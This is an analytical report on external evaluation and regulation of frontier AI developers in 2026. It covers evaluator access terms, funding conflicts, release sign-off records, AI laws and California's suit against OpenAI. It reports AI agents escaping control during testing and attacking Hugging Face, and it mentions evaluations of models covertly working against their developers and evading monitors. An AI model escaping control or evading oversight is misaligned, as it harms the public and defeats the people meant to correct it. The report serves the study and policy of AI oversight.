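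On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter on what such arrangements would need. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five:

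1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, has other significant commercial business with them, or pays them according to their findings, and they keep full editorial control.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as security or privacy.
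4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering results, and funding continues in spite of them.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including the systems that senior staff use for similar risk assessments and private conversations with relevant staff.

Some signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they would benefit from wide access and steady funding. That is a reason to examine the conditions, but most are justified. For example, if the company could end an evaluator's funding after a bad report, readers couldn't tell whether a good report was sincere.

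The companies were less keen on the third condition. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same information can be useful to both rivals and risk assessors, so this conflict would arise even if everyone acted in good faith.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the access it gives them varies with each evaluation and can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

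| | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Code, data, reinforcement learning records and checkpoints for agreed models and periods; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions whose effects Apollo can explain |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
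| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected released and unreleased models, tests and results, safety case documents; researchers who can give context | Findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What models' internal workings show during training | Training runs and model internals, using Goodfire's own platform | Some lessons and findings; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

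Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. METR can set its own priorities within a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, on whether its monitors recognise bad behaviour, but the two had not yet settled its scope.

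UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

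Publication has further conditions. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how that affects what readers can check. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff switched a monitor off for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn that the monitor had been off.

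### Whether the terms keep the promise

thezvi calls the four assessors good choices and welcomes the work, but thinks the terms plainly fall short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and none of the four checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. (Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest.) He also points out that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. In an NPR report that Boise State Public Radio republished, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to them.

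The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all of whom had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this when Altman had already made a public commitment, and getting no good answer.

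The main facts here don't depend on the word of dismissed employees, who may want to make their former employer look bad. Apollo has published its own restrictions, and OpenAI doesn't claim that the assessors have the same access as employees. thezvi also reports that the company said it dismissed the employees for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they could discourage remaining staff from speaking freely to the new assessors.

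OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It also wants to balance access against security and confidentiality. The concern about confidentiality is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen a company's methods could later work for a rival.

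Still, the risk of leaks is a better reason to limit what evaluators take away or publish than to limit what they see. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. These controls reduced the risk of leaks, and the researchers still had what they called "a deep level of access". The publication terms were strict, however. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is clearly better than those terms.

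Narrow access matters most when the evaluators find nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. If the evaluators' access would let them find 80% of such problems, a clean report lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would let them find only 40%, a clean report lowers the chance to about 13%. The two reports could have identical conclusions, so readers need to know what the evaluators could look for.

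Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step towards better ones. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and it can support that description by carrying out the 2027 assessment with the broader access it has described and by agreeing a wide scope for METR's second assessment. For now, the agreements are useful commissioned research on important questions, but they don't fulfil the September promise.

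### What Anthropic has done about its own pledge

Anthropic began with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September. A month later it gave METR employee-like access, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, another Reuters report, gives the details. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

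Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- The third adds employee-like access, and METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. For now, the arrangement doesn't meet the open letter's condition of full editorial control.

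So Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, and on access it has gone well beyond OpenAI. But even when an evaluator has very good access, readers may not be able to check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found the near-doubling in the company's pace of improvement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

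ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risk. He also says this assessment began well before the embedding pledge and is separate from it.

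His argument is plausible, but he acknowledges that the information is also commercially sensitive, so redacting it serves the company's interest as well as the public's. Readers can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. A second evaluator with the same access could help by reading the concealed evidence and reporting whether it supports METR's interpretation. The open letter's condition about differing viewpoints would be especially useful here.

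### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator with excellent access can still depend financially on the company it is judging. Suppose one developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year, and an unflattering report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The report would then cost the evaluator an expected $1.5 million in the next year alone. The prospect of that loss can soften the evaluator's conclusions even if nobody asks it to.

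The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report, says that Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, and that pooled or government money should replace this arrangement in the long term. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership that includes a joint business group, which appears to conflict with the open letter's condition against other significant commercial business. Accenture may still do competent technical work, but an unwelcome finding could put its other business with Anthropic at risk as well as the evaluation fee.

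METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and was to fund its own work at Anthropic. But critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence. Sacks points to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that few qualified people are without such ties. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR can disclose these connections and keep people away from work that affects their friends or former employers, but it would struggle to avoid such connections altogether.

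OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. He thinks Goodfire's new agreement with OpenAI looks much like contract work, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers. Hiring experts to improve a model's safety is fine, but the public should count Goodfire mainly as help for OpenAI and give less weight to its role as an independent check.

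Assessors that refuse company money have to raise it elsewhere, which can take up much of their leaders' time. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) describes leaders spending a lot of their time on fundraising while they looked for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has also struggled to hire enough researchers. If the few qualified organisations are busy with one company, another can truthfully say that it couldn't find an assessor.

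A pooled fund would make evaluators' pay depend less on their findings. Every developer could contribute according to its revenue or computing power, and a separate board could choose the evaluators and renew their contracts. Developers would still want influence over that board, so they should have no power to remove an evaluator after an unfavorable report. A government could fund the work instead, but evaluators would then need protection from ministers who wanted a national company to succeed.

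### Towards shared standards

Each evaluator now has to negotiate its own terms, usually with a company that could choose someone else. On 14 October, METR tried to strengthen its negotiating position by publishing its approach, which calls for private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. The open letter's signatories want conditions like theirs to be standardised, codified and enforced. They point to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which a few evaluators have begun to use.

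An industry standards body could turn such terms into a common contract. The contract might set a minimum testing period, limit redactions to a few defined grounds, and require every report to list any evidence the evaluators requested but did not receive. This would make it harder for a company to reject a demanding evaluator in favour of a more lenient one. The body could also accredit evaluators and investigate complaints, including disputes brought by dismissed staff and rejected evaluators.

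The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, already publishes guidance in this area. It says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that its members differ in their aims and methods. Such an association knows the practical difficulties and could reach agreement quickly, but its members would be writing the rules for their own inspection. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. A standards body should therefore give evaluators, independent scientists and representatives of the public enough votes to outvote the developers.

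Standardising too early is also risky. If a contract specified 20 working days and a fixed list of documents, companies might treat that minimum as all they ever had to give. The standard could reduce this risk by fixing the evaluator's rights, such as the right to report a refusal, and leaving the choice of tests open.

### What a sign-off record should contain

Whoever approves a release should leave a record that lets others see how the evidence led to the decision. System cards describe many tests, but a list of results doesn't show which of them the approvers relied on. A useful record can be short. In this invented example, a company is releasing a model that may have crossed a biological threshold:

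| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the company is approving | The model for public use with biological filters on, and no access to the unfiltered version |
| Tests relied on | Agent tasks and a small laboratory trial, both reassuring |
| Tests discounted, and why | A question set that raised an alarm, because reviewers found a quarter of the answers wrongly marked |
| Dissent | One reviewer says the correctly marked questions still raise the alarm; the testing team replies that too few remain |
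| Conditions for withdrawal | Two confirmed ways past the filters within 30 days, or an outside trial in which novices gain more than five percentage points |
| Names | Who recommended, who approved, and who can suspend access |

The discounted test deserves the most attention. With the prior odds and likelihood ratios used earlier for three independent tests, one alarm and two reassuring results leave a 16% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the company throws out the alarm, the odds become 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36, a probability of about 2.7%. A company with a 5% limit could then rule out a crossing, so the judgement that the question set was faulty would have decided the release.

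Staff may be right to dismiss an alarming test result as flawed, since many real tests contain errors. But the record should also show whether they looked as carefully for errors in tests with reassuring results. If a third of all tests have a flaw serious enough to discount them, and staff inspect only those that raise alarms, they will discard a third of the alarming results and none of the reassuring ones, even though each decision will look reasonable by itself.

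Dissenters should write their own objections before the decision, and the approvers should answer in writing. A summary by the person defending the release will probably be weaker than the original objection. The board should see the full exchange, and the public version should at least include the fact that someone disagreed and what they disagreed about. An empty dissent entry isn't very reassuring unless the record also shows who had the chance to object and how long they had.

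The conditions for withdrawal must be observable. A condition such as "new evidence of serious risk" would leave the company arguing after an incident about whether the evidence was new or the risk serious. Two confirmed ways to bypass a filter are much easier to recognise, although somebody still has to look for them. The record should give someone who didn't approve the release the power to suspend access, because the approvers would have to admit a mistake before acting.

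## What the law fixes and what it leaves to developers

Companies still decide most of what goes into a sign-off record, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some of it. These laws mostly require a developer to write a safety framework, show it to the public or a regulator, and follow it. They name the broad kinds of harm the framework must cover, but the developer chooses the tests and decides which results would stop a release.

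The table covers three of these laws. It also includes the voluntary White House Accord and the June 2026 draft on which a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is based.

| | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
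| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's, from January 2027 | A new state office; the attorney general brings cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal draft | Publish a framework; disclose risk assessments before release | Licensed auditors, every six months | $1 million per violation per day |
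| White House Accord | Maintain internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | None |

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay at most $1 million for one violation in California, or about ten and a half minutes' revenue. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Under the federal draft, a violation that lasted 90 days could cost $90 million, or about 16 hours' revenue.

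### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act says little about how to do this. The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

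Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This probably explains why OpenAI lists manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. It decides which tiers are acceptable, allows a safety margin, and justifies these choices to the AI Office. If the developer judges a risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

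Two developers could follow this procedure and reach opposite decisions. Suppose one sets its limit at a 20-percentage-point increase in novices' success at dangerous laboratory tasks and subtracts a 5-point margin, so that it must strengthen safeguards above 15 points. A model with a measured gain of 17 points would need stronger safeguards. If the other developer sets its limit at 30 points with the same margin, it can release the same model as it is.

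The AI Office doesn't have to accept both justifications. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can therefore disagree with a developer's criteria as well as check whether the developer followed them. But the AI Office has no agreed formula for the right limit either, so it has to argue for its judgement.

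### California's SB 53

California first considered a stronger law, SB 1047. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the 2024 bill would have barred developers from using models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI systems were likely to develop.

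*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. In the law's findings, the California Legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That statement doesn't itself set a standard of care. An analysis for the Legislature called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

A large developer has to describe how it sets its thresholds, assesses its models and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it must also publish reports on its models' capabilities and risks, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal assessments of catastrophic risk, and report "critical safety incidents". Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue.

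The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts if it gets around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face triggered no disclosure rule. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

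This was quite a change from a year earlier, when OpenAI (2025) had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Accepting the Code would have spared companies from doing similar work twice, and the Code is more demanding than SB 53 in some respects. But California would have depended on regulators in Brussels to notice a breach. A federal agreement could have been much weaker, depending on its terms.

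### Other states and the people who check

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53 but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California normally allows. Illinois's SB 315 also resembles SB 53 and adds annual audits from 2028.

An audit can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it is less useful when the promise is weak. If a developer's framework calls for "appropriate" biological testing, and its staff decide that a question set is appropriate, an auditor may have no grounds to object.

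Two California bills dealt with the organisations that check developers. Early versions of one, SB 813, proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. These organisations would have needed their own standards, so a developer would no longer have been the only one choosing the criteria. But if developers can choose who certifies them, the most lenient organisation may attract the most business. Legal protection makes this worse, because a certificate that was too easy to get could weaken an injured person's claim.

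AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. These measures would help more with auditors' independence than with the choice of tests, because even an honest auditor can only check a company against whatever standard applies.

### The federal bill and the White House Accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a broad federal AI law in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its rules for frontier developers. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action. It sets no probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable. Auditors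 with full access to a company's records, staff and systems would check every six months whether the company was following its own safety plan.

The sponsors then split the draft into several bills and introduced the frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Trahan's office said the bill would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

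Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This would have stopped states from experimenting with stricter rules. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a version that would keep more protective state laws in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

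The bill has not become law, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress but think states may still move faster. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees bipartisan support for making risk frameworks mandatory but considers the timing uncertain under divided government.

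For now, the main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. Still, if a company falsely told customers that it had an external auditor, a state could argue that it had deceived them.

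### Why legislators leave the tests open

The best argument for this approach is that tests become outdated faster than laws do. If legislators had written SWE-bench Verified into law when it came out in 2024, they would have required a test on which even a perfect model could score only about 84%. OpenAI could stop using the benchmark once it found the flaws, but the legislature would have had to amend the law.

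Developers also know more than legislators about their own models. They can see early checkpoints, training data and records of internal use, and they employ many of the people who understand the models. An official who had to specify a detailed test without that knowledge could easily choose the wrong one. A company could then train its model to pass the test, or spend money on it instead of on a more serious risk.

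*Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi, lead writer Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, frames this case as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. It leaves companies to design and disclose their own ways of managing risk, and gives public bodies some power to verify the companies' claims.

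A year of practice should be more useful to legislators than guesses. If ten developers report what they tested and what later went wrong, officials can start to learn which tests detected those problems early. The July attack has already exposed a gap in the reporting rules, which didn't cover it, and even OpenAI wants the state to close that gap.

Verification is less developed than trust, though. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject. Few people have the expertise needed for this work, and companies and governments compete to hire them. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives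 developers' incident reports.

### What a vague framework allows

When the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose developer A promises outside testers 20 working days with every model. It keeps the promise for nine releases but gives them only 15 days for the tenth. Developer B promises "suitable external testing" and gives testers two days with each model. Over ten releases, A provides 195 days of testing and B provides 20, but A could be fined up to $1 million for breaking its framework once, while B has probably complied with its own.

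Vague wording also makes it difficult to show that a company has broken its framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. At that level, the company's framework calls for protection against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use. Whether OpenAI complied depends on what counts as large-scale use and how much protection is enough, and the framework, which OpenAI wrote, leaves both open.

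The public also can't easily compare developers that use different tests. If one company reports that its model solved 40% of its private cybersecurity tasks and another reports 70% on a different set, nobody can tell from those scores which model is more dangerous. This weakens the argument that SB 53 will produce evidence for later laws, because officials may be unable to combine the records that different developers build up over time.

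As supporters can point out, publishing a framework is better than keeping it secret because outsiders can criticise it, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored twelve frameworks. But a company does not break the law by scoring low, and criticism will change its behaviour only if customers, investors or staff care enough.

The law could require more without setting a pass mark. It could require every developer to run a small common set of tests, which an independent scientific body would replace each year, and to report the results alongside those from its own tests. It could also require each framework to state which results would stop a release. Developers would keep control of most of their testing, and a regulator could compare developers and notice when one changed its own limit. The common tests would sometimes be poor, but they would do limited damage if no score led automatically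 to approval or refusal.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Both laws are much older than frontier AI, and neither depends on SB 53's definition of an incident.

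The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight, and that it failed to follow its internal policies.

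According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

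OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address misaligned behaviour, and would keep working with the attorney general. He also cited the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state has not yet proved its allegations in court.

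The court could decide the deception claim by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did, without having to decide how safe testing ought to be. If the company had promised constant oversight and nobody was watching, the promise would be misleading whether or not constant oversight was necessary.

The nuisance claim does require the court to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. A judge would have to weigh the danger against the benefit, much as in the rule for release decisions, but would also count the public's losses. OpenAI's point about other companies would be less persuasive here, because a problem shared by every developer can still endanger the public. The point might be stronger if OpenAI showed that no known safeguard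 could have prevented the attack.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California's suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the state wins, the court will have to decide how specific its order should be. An order to test models "safely" would leave OpenAI much of its current discretion, while one that specified a particular sandbox could be out of date within a year.

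The court order could matter more than the fines. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would pay $400,000 between them. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

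Four non-profit groups went further in a separate suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. As evidence, the groups cite the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. If a court accepted that no reliable method of control exists, a developer couldn't defend itself just by showing it had followed its framework.

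## Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

A developer can usually rewrite the framework it has promised to follow. METR found that developers commonly say in their policies that they will update them periodically, and explain how. They have good reason to make updates, because models start to score near the maximum on existing tests and researchers discover risks that nobody had listed.

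But a developer can also use this freedom to let a model through. If a model scores 22 against a limit of 20, the company can hold it back or announce that it now understands the test better and the limit should be 25. That claim might be true. To judge it, outsiders can look at how the change came about and how it affects other cases. They can't check it against a final standard, because that standard would need support too (the problem of the criterion again).

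### Improving a standard without a perfect one

Early thermometer makers had no perfect standard either. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how people first judged heat by touch and trusted the earliest instruments, which had no scale, because these mostly agreed with touch. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading. Scientists came to trust it over touch, although its agreement with touch had been their original reason for trusting it.

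Adding a scale created a new problem, because mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44, and nobody had an independent measure of the true temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type to see which type was most consistent. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. Physicists later used the theory of heat, which such instruments had helped them develop, to correct air thermometers as well.

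Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each new standard starts from an older one, keeps most of its verdicts and corrects some of them. People can recognise the improvement without knowing the final truth, for example because instruments agree more closely or work over a wider range. AI evaluators could copy Regnault by having two teams write separate versions of a test and preferring the kind of test whose versions agree. Unlike Regnault's choice between mercury and air thermometers, though, their choice can affect whether a company launches a product.

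Nelson Goodman gave a similar account of rules of reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People accept a rule because it fits the inferences they think are good, and accept an inference because it fits their rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, people change whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied this method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which principles and judgements agree. If a rule clears every model that scores below 20% on a cybersecurity test, and a model that scored 12% then breaks into a well-defended system, the developer should change the rule. But if staff feel that a model scoring 30% must be harmless and can't say why, they should probably keep the rule.

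A developer could also reach equilibrium by always giving up whatever would delay a launch. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised a related objection to Goodman in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980): some gamblers might, even after reflection, accept the rule that a losing streak makes a win more likely. Rawls partly answered this problem by starting from considered judgements, which exclude those people make when they are frightened or stand to gain from the answer. By that standard, a developer's opinion that its own finished model is safe enough is a poor starting point, and the opinion of outsiders with the same evidence would be better.

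Imre Lakatos judged a change to a theory by what it does for cases other than the one that prompted it. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he called a series of changes progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates known facts. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune within about a degree of the calculated position. When Mercury strayed too, they tried the same repair with a planet they called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, so his distinction can rarely be used to judge a change on the day it is made. It suggests waiting to see how a revised release standard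 handles a model or risk that its writers didn't have in mind.

### Five checks on a revision

These accounts suggest five questions, and outsiders can often answer them from published documents:

1. Did the developer announce the change before it knew the results for the model affected? Suppose two rules would each wrongly clear 10% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. A developer that picks one rule in advance clears 10% of these models. A developer that waits for the results and then picks whichever rule clears the model lets through 19%, even though both rules are equally good.
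2. Did it re-score older models under the new rule, and the new model under the old one? If the only verdict that changes is the one on the model awaiting release, the developer has a lot to explain.
3. Would the reasons persuade someone who had never heard of the current model? Wrong answers in a marking scheme are a reason to repair a test whichever model is taking it.
4. Who gains? A change that costs the developer time or money is easier to believe, although a company under public pressure can gain from looking strict.
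5. What would reverse it? A developer that relaxes a rule because a risk looks small should name an observation that would bring the rule back.

A revision can be justified despite a bad answer to one question. OpenAI found many of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by studying models' results, but the late discovery was no reason to keep relying on the test. Re-scoring results under both the old and new rules can make up for bad timing, since it shows how much the change affects the verdicts.

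### How METR re-scored its models

METR's time horizons are a good example of re-scoring. In January 2026 METR released a new version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, with the larger set of tasks described earlier. It also re-scored older models:

| | Original estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes | +56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

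Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's in the original estimates and 1.5 times in the new ones, though neither model had changed. Comparing the new figure for Opus 4.5 with the old one for GPT-5 would have given 2.3, which is wrong by either measure. No single conversion factor would have fixed this, because GPT-5's estimate rose five times as much as Opus 4.5's in percentage terms.

METR's January revision raised both estimates in the table. In March METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so its changes didn't all move the results in one direction.

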